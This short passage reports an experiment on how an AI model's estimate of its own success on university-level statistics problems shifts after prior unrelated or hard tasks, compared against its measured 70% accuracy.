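In new conversations without memory, the model estimated on average that it solves 80% of university-level statistics problems. The average was 78% after five unrelated summaries and 65% after five hard statistics problems, which nobody marked. The hard problems therefore lowered the estimate by 15 points compared with new conversations (95% interval 11.5 to 18.5). We ran 144 conversations in each condition, using the same nine wordings of the question, and the model never refused to answer. In a separate test, the model solved 280 of 400 randomly chosen problems, or 70%.
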